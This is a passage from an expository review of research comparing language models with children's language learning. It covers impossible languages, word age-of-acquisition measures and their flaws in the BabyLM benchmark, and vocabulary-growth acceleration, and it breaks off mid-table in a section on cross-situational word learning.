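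Kallini and colleagues think the cause is a preference for information locality, the tendency of words that predict each other to be close together. In English, "the" usually comes just before a noun or an adjective. Shuffling can move related words far apart, so nearby words become less informative. Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, tested this explanation by measuring how uncertain the next symbol remains when a learner knows only the few before it. The uncertainty is 2 bits if four equally likely words can follow, and 4 bits if sixteen can. Both Transformers and LSTMs had more trouble with languages with higher local uncertainty, whether these were altered human languages or artificial ones built for the experiment.

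### Results in other languages

The first experiments used only English. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, repeated the shuffles and reversals in 12 languages, using translations of the same sentences, which totalled about 10 million words in English. In 11 languages, the real version had a lower average perplexity than all its altered versions at every checkpoint. In the other, Italian, swapping neighbouring words gave a slightly lower perplexity than the real version, but the difference was not statistically significant. In some languages, the advantage of the real version shrank later in training.

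The models did not separate all real languages from all impossible ones. Russian, Turkish and Arabic had higher perplexities than a version of English shuffled in groups of three. This failure is less informative because perplexity also depends on how a language is split into tokens.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text in nine languages and on six altered versions of each. They found much weaker separation between real and altered languages, even when they compared each language only with its own altered versions. The real language was easier to learn in only 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce.

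The results varied widely between the alterations. The real language was easier than the version with neighbouring words swapped in eight of the nine languages. It was easier than the fully reversed version, and than the version with the first and third words exchanged, in only two languages each. Full reversal keeps neighbouring words together, and exchanging two words leaves most of the sentence intact, so a learner that prefers locality should find both fairly easy. The results therefore fit the locality explanation better than they fit a general human-like resistance to impossible languages.

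Ziv and colleagues also divided text into tokens differently and left out the gradual start to training that Kallini and colleagues had used. They acknowledge that such choices might have changed the result, but argue that if learning curves really reveal which languages are humanly possible, the result should not depend on these details.

Two studies also had mixed results. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that GPT-2 learned a language with an artificial negation rule based on odd and even numbers about as well as English. The final loss for that language was 0.97 times the loss for English, compared with 1.26 times for reversed English. In *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026), models learned English more easily than one altered version but less easily than another.

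### Larger models

Larger models might show a different pattern. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models of several sizes on altered versions of the BabyLM text. The table shows how much higher each model's perplexity was on the altered text than on the matching control.

| Alteration | GPT-2, 114 million weights | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
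|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 39.3% |
| Fixed shuffle | 58.3% | 36.6% | 17.0% |
| Even-odd shuffle | 30.3% | 15.0% | 10.1% |
| Reversal of part of the sentence | 9.9% | 6.9% | 2.9% |
| Counting rule | 32.9% | 13.2% | 1.2% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models rely less on grammatical form and more on meaning, which lets them master impossible languages. But the Llama and Qwen models had learned English from huge amounts of text before this experiment. They may have learned to convert the altered sentences back into familiar ones, which a child learning a first language could not do.

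Size alone had a less regular effect. Among the Qwen models, the gap for the fixed shuffle stayed at about 22% from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters and fell to 17% only at 14 billion. To separate the effect of size from that of earlier training, researchers would have to train large models from scratch on the altered languages.

### From faster learning to a human bias

Kallini and colleagues showed that GPT-2 does not learn every language equally well, which is enough to reject the strongest version of Chomsky's claim. But this result does not by itself show that the model shares the bias that shapes human languages.

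Perplexity is difficult to interpret because it depends on how predictable a language is as well as how well a model has learned it. Yang and colleagues rearranged noun phrases such as "the three interesting books". Some of the new orders, such as "books three the interesting", are not the normal order in any known language, yet models had lower perplexity on them than on the original text. This is probably because each rearranged version used one fixed order, while real languages allow exceptions, such as "a beautiful five days" in English.

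In a different test, Yang and colleagues checked how often each model preferred the order it had been trained on to the alternative. The results were more human-like, because models trained on the two unattested orders showed this preference less reliably than models trained on the real language. Whether the models seem sensitive to human word order can therefore depend on the measure.

Hunter (2024) argues in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones* that the counting experiment has a separate flaw. Linguists say that human languages place words by phrase structure instead of by counting. But the control placed S directly after the verb, so the experiment compared a distance of four words with no distance. A model could prefer the control only because the verb and S are adjacent.

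Hunter suggests a control in which S follows the object of the verb, however long the object is. This rule would give "He clean the bookshelf S with glee", while the counting rule gives "He clean the bookshelf with glee S". Both languages separate S from the verb, but only Hunter's requires the learner to recognise a phrase.

Researchers also disagree about which languages are impossible. Kallini and colleagues ranked their languages from less to more impossible, but acknowledged that linguists have no agreed definition of an impossible language. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) calls this ranking arbitrary, because no theory explains why one language should rank above another.

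The evidence from humans is also limited. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) describes a brain-imaging experiment by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues in which people learned rules of a foreign language, some based on phrase structure and others on word position. Ziv and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that the two kinds of rule engage different brain regions. But *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply by co-authors of the original GPT-2 study, points out that the participants learned the impossible version of Italian about as accurately and quickly as the real one.

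This weakens the argument in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) that a model cannot be a model of human learning if it learns even some impossible languages. If people can also learn the rules of such languages in a laboratory, success alone does not distinguish models from people. However, Hunter notes that people may solve a counting rule with abilities they do not use to acquire language naturally. We therefore cannot infer how a child would fare from how quickly adults learn in an experiment, and it would be unethical to raise a child on an impossible language to find out.

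In their reply, the co-authors propose that the biases needed for language may be softer and more general than linguists have assumed. A preference for locality could help with many tasks besides language. Even a weak preference might matter because, as Ziv and colleagues note, small differences in how easily people learn a pattern could grow over generations of speakers.

But locality does not explain why children use phrase structure to form questions, which the networks trained on child-directed speech mostly failed to do. A learner can therefore find English easier to learn than shuffled English and still lack the bias that Chomsky's argument is about.

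## The order in which words are learned

Researchers know the age at which children start to say each of hundreds of words, but they know the age of mastery for only a few points of grammar. The English checklist in Wordbank covers about 650 words. Vocabulary is therefore one of the best areas for comparing the order in which children and models learn. But a language model gives a word like "shoe" some probability even before training, so researchers must decide how high that probability has to be to count as knowing the word.

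### From surprisal to an age of acquisition

Most later studies use or adapt a method from Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*. They trained four models on 852 million tokens from books and Wikipedia: two one-way models, an LSTM and GPT-2, and two that also use later words, a two-way LSTM and BERT. Chang and Bergen studied the 611 checklist words that the models treat as a single token, and followed four steps for each word:

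1. Collect up to 512 examples of the word from text the model was not trained on.
2. At about 200 checkpoints, calculate the word's average surprisal in these examples.
3. Fit a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, to the averages.
4. Find the training step at which the curve has fallen halfway from chance to the lowest surprisal the model reaches for that word. This step is the word's age of acquisition.

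Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 30,000 words. Before training, it gives each one a probability of about 1/30,000, so the surprisal of "shoe" is log₂(30,000), or 14.87 bits. If the lowest surprisal the model reaches for "shoe" is 5 bits, the threshold is (14.87 + 5)/2, or about 9.9 bits. If the curve crosses this threshold at step 10,000, that step is the word's age of acquisition.

A surprisal of 9.9 bits corresponds to a probability of only about 1 in 980. A model can reach this level for a common word without learning anything about where the word belongs. If a word makes up 1 in every 500 words, a model that assigns it that probability in every context has a surprisal of 9 bits for it, which is below the threshold.

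Early in training, the predictions of all four models moved towards the raw frequencies of words, even where this made the predictions worse. "Lollipop" is so rare that its surprisal rose above chance before it fell. The models then relied mainly on neighbouring words, and only later on wider context. *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (2024) reports a similar plateau, at which a word's surprisal matches the value expected from its frequency.

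The halfway threshold imitates the definition for children, but it marks half of one model's eventual progress rather than half of a group of children. Chang and Bergen also considered using the midpoint of the fitted sigmoid, but this sometimes gave absurd results. One fitted curve for the word "for" started at 156,753.5 bits, which put the midpoint at a tiny fraction of the first training step.

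Their main results hardly changed when they raised or lowered the threshold. According to Ficarra and colleagues, *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* did find important differences between thresholds. It also reports an average over thresholds from 50% to 95%. Researchers can use the same surprisal curves to study how fast vocabulary grows, as *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) does for 609 words.

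### Which words come first

Chang and Bergen then tested which properties of a word predict when children and models learn it. The table shows the effect of each property after accounting for the others.

| Property | Children | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Frequent words earlier | Frequent words earlier |
| Length of the word | Short words earlier | Long words earlier |
| Length of the sentences it appears in | Words from short sentences earlier | The same, except in the one-way LSTM |
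| Concreteness | Concrete words earlier | No significant effect |
| Word class | Nouns first, function words such as "if" last | Verbs and adjectives before nouns and function words in one-way models; no significant effect in two-way models |

The models and children differed most in how much frequency mattered. Frequency alone explained between 91% and 94% of the variation in the models' ages of acquisition, but only about 1% in children's. All five properties together explained 43% of the variation in children's.

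The models first learned words such as "a", "and", "he" and "the", all among the most frequent 3% of the words studied. Children's first words included "ball", "mommy", "woof" and "yum". "Yum" was among the last words the models learned, along with "giraffe" and "popsicle". Children learned "if" late, although it is more frequent in speech to children than about 90% of the words studied.

Some of these differences come from the training text, since books and Wikipedia contain few sentences with "yum". The training sentences averaged 15 tokens, while those in the speech to children that Chang and Bergen used for comparison averaged 4.5. The words' frequencies in the two collections also differed substantially, despite a correlation of 0.78.

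The effect of word length is harder to explain because the models have no information about how long a word is. Chang and Bergen suggest that short words tend to have more meanings, which makes them harder to predict. Children face the same problem, but short words are also easier for them to pick out and pronounce.

Chang and Bergen conclude that the patterns of words in text can't explain why children learn concrete words early, because models that learn from these patterns don't learn concrete words early. They think the cause is children's experience of objects and people. This is plausible, but the comparison has another weakness. The data on children record when they say a word, whereas the model's score measures how well it predicts one. A child who speaks one word at a time has many uses for "ball" and almost none for "if", even if the child already understands "if" when other people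 say it.

### Where a word does not belong

Ficarra and colleagues identified a more basic problem with Chang and Bergen's method, which measured a word's surprisal only where the word occurred. A model should also give a word a low probability where it does not fit. Suppose a model gives "dog" a probability of 1/32 after both "I walked the" and "I drank the". Its surprisal of 5 bits looks good in the first context, but the same probability in the second shows that the model has not learned how people use the word.

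They therefore compared nine measures, which combine three sets of contexts with three ways of scoring. The contexts were those in which the word occurs, those in which another word occurs, or both. The three ways of scoring were:

- the model's average surprisal for the word across contexts from real text;
- the same average, but with more weight on contexts that the model itself considers typical;
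- the average distance between the model's surprisal and that of a much larger model, Llama 3.1.

For example, if Llama gives "dog" a surprisal of 15 bits after "I drank the" and the small model gives it 5, the distance is 10 bits, so the small model assigns "dog" far too high a probability there. Chang and Bergen's measure, the average surprisal in contexts where the word occurs, is one of the nine.

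The halfway rule did not suit all nine measures, because some curves rose and fell during training. Ficarra and colleagues instead counted a word as learned once its curve had settled, that is, once no two later values differed by more than a small fixed amount. This works for curves of any shape, but it does not show whether the model has learned the word well.

One study trained GPT-2 on three collections of text: 29 million tokens from CHILDES, the 100-million-word BabyLM corpus, and about 600 million words from books, Wikipedia and subtitles. It then compared the order in which the models and children learned up to 305 words. None of its nine measures of the models' learning gave an order that matched children's well on any of the collections. The strongest correlation, positive or negative, was 0.31, so the models' order explained at most about 10% of the variation in children's.

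Models trained on speech to children still did not learn words in the same order as children. By some measures, models trained on the BabyLM corpus came closer to children than those trained on CHILDES. The two collections differ in both size and content, so we can't tell which difference caused this. But the results make it unlikely that Chang and Bergen's models differed from children only because they were trained on books and Wikipedia.

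The nine measures also disagreed with one another. "Truck" was among the first ten words learned according to one measure and among the last ten according to another. Frequency was the best single predictor for most measures, but two of them had almost no relationship with any of the properties tested. A researcher who reports only one measure may therefore describe an order that another reasonable measure would contradict.

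### Predicting children's ages from a finished model

Other researchers have asked whether surprisal from a fully trained model, without any earlier checkpoints, can help predict when children learn a word. A word that even a fully trained model finds hard to predict might also be hard for a child to learn.

Eva Portelance and colleagues (2023) tested this in five languages and found that surprisal improved predictions of children's ages of acquisition. Ficarra and colleagues point out that this does not contradict their own finding, because final surprisal indicates how predictable a word is, not when the model learned it. Chang and Bergen found correlations of about 0.9 between a word's final surprisal and when their models learned it, but mainly because both depend on the word's frequency. After they accounted for frequency, the correlations fell to between 0.22 and 0.46.

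Portillo López (2026), in *From Exposure to Expectation*, tested whether surprisal helps predict when children learn Spanish words, beyond what frequency already predicts. He took the ages at which children learn 225 nouns and counted how often each noun occurred in about 136,000 words of speech to children. He measured the nouns' surprisal with three language models, in a fixed sentence meaning "Mom picked up the ..." and in real sentences spoken to children.

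Children learned frequent nouns earlier (the correlation between frequency and age of acquisition was −0.59). This relationship is much stronger than the one Chang and Bergen found in English, probably because a list of nouns leaves out words like "if", which are frequent but learned late. Children learned nouns with higher surprisal slightly later, but these nouns also tended to be rarer. Frequency and word length together explained 37.5% of the variation in age of acquisition. Adding surprisal explained at most another 1.1 percentage points, and none of the six versions of surprisal made a reliable difference.

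The result also does not support a simple version of error-driven learning, the theory that people learn most when their expectations are wrong. If children learn more from surprising uses of a word, they should learn a word earlier when its contexts are less predictable, once frequency is taken into account. Portillo López found no reliable effect in that direction, though he did not design the study to test the theory.

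Although the models did not predict when children learn words, one of them predicted how long 45 Chilean adults looked at each word while reading, beyond what frequency and word length could explain. It did so even when it received only the previous three words. The models' poor predictions about children were therefore not simply due to a failure to learn Spanish.

### The BabyLM score

The BabyLM organisers began scoring models on age of acquisition in 2025. Charpentier and colleagues explain that the software applies Chang and Bergen's method to a model's checkpoints, then correlates the resulting ages with children's ages from Wordbank. Scores are correlations multiplied by 100, so a perfect match would score 100, no relationship would score 0, and the exact reverse of children's order would score −100.

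The software takes its example sentences from C4, a collection of web pages. A child may learn "shoe" from sentences like "Put your other shoe on", but on a web page the word is more likely to appear in a product description or a news story. The score therefore depends partly on how well a model handles writing that young children never encounter. The score also uses only contexts in which the word occurs, the limitation that Ficarra and colleagues had criticised.

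The score counted towards a separate award for resemblance to people. The winner in the Strict-Small track, a model called MoEP, did particularly well on age of acquisition.

### A failed run with a high score

While developing AMLM, Edman and Fraser found by accident how misleading the score could be. *Mask and You Shall Receive* describes a training run with a batch size too small for its learning rate, so the model made large adjustments based on too little text. Its prediction error rose sharply and never came back down. Edman and Fraser still ran the full set of tests on this model, and also on an untrained network. The table compares both with the successful model and two of the organisers' GPT-BERT baselines.

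| Test | Successful model | Failed run | Untrained network | Causal baseline | Masked baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 71.4 | 59.0 | 48.8 | 71.7 | 70.4 |
| Language understanding | 69.8 | 57.7 | 62.1 | 65.1 | 66.0 |
| Properties of concepts | 54.2 | 82.2 | 50.0 | 52.8 | 53.6 |
| Endings of invented adjectives | 22.3 | 78.1 | 77.4 | 59.2 | 2.7 |
| Past tense of invented verbs | 6.2 | −12.1 | −16.2 | 12.9 | 28.7 |
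| Age of acquisition | −0.9 | 34.2 | 0.0 | −3.9 | 0.3 |
| Average of all ten tests | 38.3 | 45.4 | 36.2 | 41.2 | 38.2 |

The failed run did much worse on grammar and language understanding, as expected. But it had the highest average score, and it scored 34.2 on age of acquisition, while the successful model and both baselines scored close to zero.

The test with adjectives was even less trustworthy. It checks whether a model chooses between "-ness" and "-ity" for invented adjectives as people do. A network with random weights scored 77.4, although it had learned nothing about English. This may be because the two forms can differ in their number of tokens. An untrained network gives every token roughly the same probability, so it tends to give a higher probability to whichever form has fewer tokens. If people happen to prefer the same forms, the network's choices will match theirs.

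These two tests account for the failed run's lead. Without the age-of-acquisition score, the failed run would still have averaged 46.7, compared with 42.7 for the successful model. Without either score, the successful model would have led by 45.2 to 42.8.

Edman and Fraser conclude that BLiMP and the language-understanding tasks seem trustworthy, because failed and untrained models do badly on them. They recommend treating most of the other scores with caution.

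### How a broken model can resemble children

Edman and Fraser do not explain why the failed run did so well on age of acquisition, but the way the score works suggests several possibilities.

The score depends on when a model learns words relative to one another, not on how well it learns them. Under Chang and Bergen's rule, the threshold for each word depends on the model's lowest surprisal for that word. If a model's surprisal for "shoe" falls only from 14.9 to 14.3 bits, the word counts as learned at 14.6 bits, although the model can barely predict it. The software can then compare the model's ages of acquisition for such words with children's, as if the model had learned them.

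Chance could also explain the correlation, especially if the failed run produced usable curves for only a few words. If there were no real relationship, a correlation of 0.34 or stronger, in either direction, would occur about a third of the time with ten words and almost never with 300.

A third possibility is that the failure disrupted the order in which models normally learn words. Models without such a failure tend to learn frequent function words first and rare concrete nouns late, roughly the opposite of children. Disrupting this order could make a model look more like a child without giving it any of a child's abilities or experience.

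The score also varied widely among working models. Three of Edman and Fraser's models scored −15.0, −0.9 and 16.3. These models differed in how many words the training procedure hid and whether they received information about parts of words. Neither difference is obviously related to the order in which children learn words, and each score came from a single run, so much of the variation may be noise.

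To show that a high score reflects a real resemblance to children, researchers would at least need to repeat the training run, report how many words had usable curves, and find out why a failed run can score 34.2. The high scores of broken and untrained networks don't prove, however, that MoEP won its award by luck.

### The rule in 2026

According to Yang and colleagues, whose Qiushi Engine led the Strict-Small ranking in September 2026, the current software sets the score to zero if fewer than three words have usable ages, or if a correlation at least as strong would arise by chance more than 10% of the time. Any other correlation counts, including negative ones. The organisers do not seem to have used this rule in 2025, because that year's scores include values such as 0.3 and −0.9. With a list of about 650 words, these are far too close to zero to pass the second condition, so the rule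 would have set them to zero.

The rule removes many meaningless small differences. Nine of the ten leading entries in September scored zero, and the tenth scored −15.1. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (Meyer, 2026) reports results for eight other models, including the organisers' two GPT-2 baselines. Five scored zero, and three scored between −11.6 and −20.5.

But the rule might not have caught the failed run. A correlation of 0.342 passes if it comes from about 25 words or more. The software checks whether a correlation is likely to be due to chance, but not whether the model has learned to predict the words.

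The rule also means that a model that learns nothing can score higher than one that learns words in the wrong order. An untrained network's surprisal does not change, so it should have no usable ages and score zero. The GPT-2 baselines score about −12 because they learn words in an order slightly opposed to children's.

This can change the ranking, because age of acquisition is one of nine equally weighted measures. The tenth entry, BabySteps, had the highest average of the ten models on the language tasks, but its age-of-acquisition score of −15.1 lowered its overall score by about 1.7 points, to 40.86. With a zero on that measure, it would have scored about 42.5 overall, above the leader's 42.25. BabySteps may learn words in a less childlike order than the others, but a model that produces no usable ages also avoids the penalty.

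Teams that train many models can also benefit from luck. Even if there is no real relationship with the order in which children learn words, about one model in 20 should pass with a positive score. With 300 words, that score would be at least 9.5 and would add about one point to the overall average, more than twice the leader's margin over the best model from another team.

### Comparing models with one another

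The surprisal threshold is easier to defend for comparing models with each other than for comparing them with children. In *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds*, Ma, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained models on pictures taken before and after an action, with a sentence describing the action. Some models learned only to predict the words, while others also learned to predict one picture from the other picture and the sentence. The paper compares how soon the models learned each word and how well they predicted it after the same number of training steps.

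Predicting pictures helped the models more with verbs than with nouns, provided they also had enough training on the sentences. The benefit was greatest for verbs such as "open" and "slice", whose results are visible in the second picture, and smaller for verbs that describe how someone moves, which two still pictures barely show. Because Ma and colleagues applied the same measure to every model, they could draw this conclusion without assuming that a particular surprisal is equivalent to a child saying the word.

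## How fast vocabulary grows

Researchers can also compare how quickly children and models learn words. Most children say their first word at about a year and add new ones slowly for several months. They learn words faster during the second year, a change psychologists call the vocabulary spurt. The change is usually gradual. When Jennifer Ganger and Michael Brent (2004) fitted curves to 38 children's vocabulary records, only a minority showed a distinct jump in the rate of learning.

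Many explanations of the vocabulary spurt assume that something in the child changes. The child might realise that things have names, or start using known words to work out new ones. For example, a child who knows "cup" and hears "whisk" while looking at a cup and a whisk can guess that the new word means the whisk.

### A spurt without a change in the learner

Accumulator models offer a simpler explanation. In these models, each word has a counter that goes up when the child has a useful experience of the word. The child learns the word when its counter reaches a threshold. Many counters rise at the same time, and some words have higher thresholds than others.

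McMurray (2007), in *Defusing the Childhood Vocabulary Explosion*, simulated a learner with 10,000 words. Each word had a counter that gained one point per time step, and the word was learned when its counter reached a threshold. The thresholds followed a bell curve centred on 4,000 points. If the curve has a standard deviation of 1,000, the learner acquires about 230 words in the first 2,000 steps and about 4,770 in the next 2,000. Vocabulary grows about 21 times as fast in the second period, even though every counter rises at the same constant speed.

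Growth accelerated even when each learned word made the remaining words harder to learn. It also accelerated when all words had the same threshold but common words received points more often. Known words may still help children learn new ones, but Mitchell and McMurray later found that this help changes only the shape and timing of growth. It cannot make growth accelerate unless the spread of word difficulty already does.

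A spurt in total vocabulary therefore cannot show whether the child has become a better learner. Hidaka (2013), in *A Computational Model Associating Learning Process, Word Attributes, and Age of Acquisition*, looked at individual words instead. The ages at which children learn a given word should follow one kind of distribution if they collect experiences at a constant rate, and another if the rate changes with age.

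Hidaka compared these predictions with parents' reports on 652 words. The constant-rate model fitted best for half of the words. For all the words together, the best model combined a threshold with a changing rate, but for many nouns it implied that learning slowed with age. Function words such as "if" fitted a model of accelerating learning more often than other words did. Hidaka's models assume that all children learn equally well and have equal opportunities to learn, so differences between children could distort these results.

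### Measuring acceleration in children

In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Michael Frank followed the same children over time with repeated vocabulary checklists. A single checklist cannot show whether a child with a large vocabulary learned efficiently from the start or sped up later.

Frank used the Rasch model, which psychologists developed for analysing tests. It gives the probability that a child says a word as

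P = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

where θ is the child's ability and δ is the word's difficulty. If the two are equal, the probability is 50%. Ability depends on the child's age t, in months:

θ(t) = ξ + κ log(t/18) + log H

Here ξ is the child's basic efficiency, 18 months is a reference age, and H is the number of waking hours in a month. The exponent κ determines how quickly ability grows with age.

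The odds of saying a word, P/(1 − P), are proportional to t^κ, where t is the child's age. If κ is 1, the odds grow in proportion to age, and so to the amount of language heard, assuming children hear about the same amount every month. Frank calls this a pure accumulator, because each exposure counts the same. If κ is above 1, later exposures count for more.

Suppose a one-year-old has a 1% chance of saying "shoe", or odds of 1 to 99. With a κ of 1, the odds double by age two, and the probability rises to 2%. With a κ of 10.6, the odds increase by a factor of 2^10.6, or about 1,550, and the probability rises to 94%.

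Frank estimated κ from the checklists of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, each of whom had at least three. The table shows the results for the five datasets, with the names of the American collections in brackets.

| Dataset | Children | Average κ | Standard deviation between children |
|---|---|---|---|
| American English (Thal) | 639 | 11.5 | 3.2 |
| American English (Smith) | 152 | 12.9 | 5.1 |
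| American English (Marchman) | 162 | 10.6 | 6.6 |
| Norwegian | 792 | 13.3 | 5.7 |
| Japanese | 96 | 11.6 | 5.5 |

He then compared four versions of the model. The simplest fixed κ at 1 and treated all children alike. The others added, one at a time, a higher κ shared by all children, differences between children in efficiency, and differences between them in κ. Each addition improved the predictions in all five datasets. The simplest version was also badly wrong about when children learn words, predicting ages from 5 months to 21 years.

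Frank also predicted the last checklist of each of 371 Norwegian children from their earlier ones. With five earlier checklists, a model with a shared high κ predicted better than one with a κ of 1 for 92% of the children. Giving each child a separate κ did not improve the predictions further. Estimating κ for each child would be useful, since Rowe, Raudenbush and Goldin-Meadow found in *The Pace of Vocabulary Growth Helps Predict Later Vocabulary Skill* that children who differ in pace also tend to differ in later vocabulary. But most children's records are too sparse for this.

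More talk from parents could not explain such a high κ, because the total amount a child has heard would have to grow about 1,550-fold between ages one and two. In four sets of recordings that Frank checked, the number of words per hour hardly changed with age.

### Growth in language models

In an interview quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*, Frank said of the data gap, "If you train GPT-2 on 30 million words, you get a nonsense generator." His experiments test whether GPT-2 lacks the acceleration he found in children.

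Frank trained GPT-2 models from scratch on CHILDES, including the children's own speech. He made 18 training sets of increasing size, from 0.5 million to 24 million words, and trained ten models on each. The largest set has roughly as many words as a three-year-old has heard. He plotted the surprisal of 609 checklist words against the amount of training text and fitted an S-shaped curve to each word, as Chang and Bergen had done to find ages of acquisition.

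The steepness of each word's curve gives its κ. The typical value was 1.16, and κ was also close to 1 when he followed single models through repeated passes over the same text. A reanalysis of Chang and Bergen's four models gave similar values, so the result is not specific to GPT-2 or to speech to children.

Frank also connected these results with scaling laws, formulas that engineers use to predict how much a model will improve with more data. The relevant one is

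L = E + B/D^β

where L is the model's average surprisal and D is the number of words in its training text. E is the surprisal that would remain even with unlimited text, because nobody can predict every word. B and β are constants estimated from the results. The exponent β determines how quickly the avoidable part of the surprisal, L − E, shrinks as the text grows.

For the checklist words, β was about 0.32. Doubling the text therefore removes about a fifth of the avoidable surprisal, since 2^(−0.32) is about 0.8. By this formula, going from 0.5 million to 1 million words lowers the average surprisal by about 1.3 bits. Going from 12 million to 24 million lowers it by only about 0.5 bits, although the second doubling adds 24 times as much text. Frank calls these "constant proportional returns", because each doubling removes the same share of what is left to learn.

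Frank calculated a similar figure for children by treating the negative log probability of saying each word as the child's loss. Children's proportional returns rose with experience, while the models' stayed constant.

The rise alone is weak evidence of acceleration, because the formula for children would produce a rise even if κ were 1. At that value, the return for a single word would increase from about 0.2 when the child has a 1% chance of saying it to 0.7 at 50%, and would approach 1 as the child mastered it. Frank acknowledges this. Only returns above 1 indicate acceleration, and whether children reach them depends on κ.

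### Does a high κ mean that children speed up?

A high κ shows acceleration only if the odds of saying a word would otherwise grow in proportion to exposure. In an accumulator with a threshold, the odds grow much faster. Suppose a child needs 50 useful exposures to a word and gets them at random, 2.5 a month on average. The probability of having reached 50 is about 7% at 16 months, 52% at 20 months and 92% at 24 months. Every exposure counts the same, but the odds increase about 140-fold while age increases by half. In the Rasch equation, this corresponds to a κ of about 12, within the range that Frank found in children.

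The model comparison therefore rules out one kind of constant-rate accumulator, but not all kinds. Frank treats McMurray's model as a case with a κ of 1, but in McMurray's simulation each word goes from unknown to known in a single step, a steeper rise than any finite κ would produce. Frank also tried a version of the Rasch model in which the probability could rise more sharply for some words than for others, and the estimates of κ remained high, between 11.6 and 15.3. But this version does not establish how steep the curves should be if children do not accelerate.

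The same problem affects the comparison with language models. A parent either ticks a word or does not, while a model's surprisal can fall gradually. Suppose a model's surprisal for "shoe" falls gradually from 12 to 6 bits, and researchers count the word as known below 9 bits. The model then counts as learning the word at a single point in training. Its κ could be very high by this measure and close to 1 by the original one, although the model learned in the same way.

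Frank partly addressed this by fitting the same S-shaped curve to both kinds of data. For children, he used the share who did not yet say each word at each age. The typical κ was between 6.3 and 10.2, still far above the models' 1.16, so the choice of curve does not explain the difference. But researchers still have to assume that the share of children who say a word should change in the same way as a model's surprisal.

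The number of times children hear a word before they say it gives better evidence of acceleration. Frank estimated this number from each word's frequency and age of acquisition, assuming that children hear about 561,000 words a month. For example, children have heard a word about 1,800 times if it makes up 1 in 5,000 words and they learn it at 16 months, but only about 170 times if it makes up 1 in 100,000 and they learn it at 30 months. Within each class of words, children needed fewer exposures to learn the later ones. This calculation does not depend on how steeply the odds rise. Hidaka also estimated that children need fewer experiences to learn most later nouns, at least up to about 30 months.

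The pattern is clearest for nouns, where age of acquisition explained 38% of the variation in the number of exposures, compared with 7% for verbs and 3% for descriptive words. The calculation compares different words, so part of the decline could come from differences between those words.

The estimates also depend on counting a word as learned when a child says it instead of when the child understands it. Frank chose speech because parents report it more reliably and the checklists cover it over a wider age range. But a child who understands "shoe" and can't yet pronounce it keeps hearing the word, and those exposures count towards the total, so the first words seem to need more exposures than they do.

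Better pronunciation could also raise κ, because a child who can suddenly pronounce many words they already knew will seem to be learning words quickly. A late start to learning would also raise κ, but could not explain the estimates alone. If nothing a child heard before nine months contributed to word learning, a pure accumulator would have a κ of 2 at 18 months, far below 10.6. Frank says the next step should be to link the model to direct tests of children's vocabulary.

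### What could make learning speed up

If children do need fewer exposures to learn a word as they get older, there are two main explanations. One is maturation, since memory, attention and processing speed all improve in early childhood. The other is learning to learn, in which children use the language they already know to learn more. For example, a child who knows the other words in "The dog is gnawing the bone" can narrow down what "gnawing" means.

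Frank cannot separate these explanations, because children grow older and gain experience at the same time. Children who start learning a new language at three or four, for example after being adopted from abroad, could help separate them. These children have more mature brains than infants but know no words of the new language. If maturation matters, they should from the start need fewer exposures to learn a word than infants do.

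Evidence on processing speed is mixed. *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood* reports that children who recognised words faster overall tended to show faster vocabulary growth. If faster recognition drives the acceleration in vocabulary growth, improvements in a child's word recognition should be associated with growth in that child's vocabulary, but the study found no specific association between them. Because the study was observational, it cannot show which affects the other.

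Standard language models do not mature, but they might become better at learning as they are trained. Large models can often use a new word correctly after a few examples in the same text, without any change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. Frank notes that it usually appears only after training on far more words than a child hears.

Researchers can also train this ability directly through meta-learning. Wentao Wang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly gave a model a few sentences containing an unfamiliar word and trained it to produce another sentence with that word. Trained this way from scratch on child-directed speech, the model learned new words from a few examples about as well as a language model trained on far more text. A network can therefore acquire this ability from the amount of language a child receives. To show that word learning accelerates as it does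 in children, researchers would also have to find that the model needs fewer examples per word as its vocabulary grows.

Another model has already produced rapid vocabulary growth. In *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network for each of eight children, using speech reconstructed from recordings in the child's home. On average, each network reached vocabulary milestones within 22 days of the age at which the child was estimated to reach them. The networks started slightly later than the children and then learned somewhat faster.

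The experiment shows that a network can reproduce the speed of children's vocabulary growth, but Raviv and colleagues built some of the acceleration into the design. They counted a word as learned after 15 correct predictions, a threshold like those in accumulator models. During training, they also increased the learning rate of the part of the network that predicts words, and timed the increase to the age at which each child knew about half of the checklist.

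## Models trained on what individual children hear and see

A language model can learn which words tend to surround "ball" without connecting the word with a ball. Children have to make that connection, which is rarely obvious from the situation. If someone says "ball" in a room with a ball, a shoe and a cup, the word could mean any of the three, or a colour, or something that isn't in the room. In a classic example from 1960 by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past, and can't tell whether the word means "rabbit", describes the running or is a call for attention.

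Since the 1990s, researchers have modelled how children might solve this problem. They can now test such models on what particular children saw and heard, using recordings from cameras worn on the children's heads.

### Comparing situations

A learner often can't tell what a word means from one scene, but can compare several scenes. In the table, a child hears "ball" three times. One type of learner adds a point to every object in view each time it hears the word. Another guesses a single meaning and keeps it until a scene contradicts it.

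| Scene | Objects in view | Points so far | Single guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ball, shoe, cup | ball 1, shoe 1, cup 1 | shoe |
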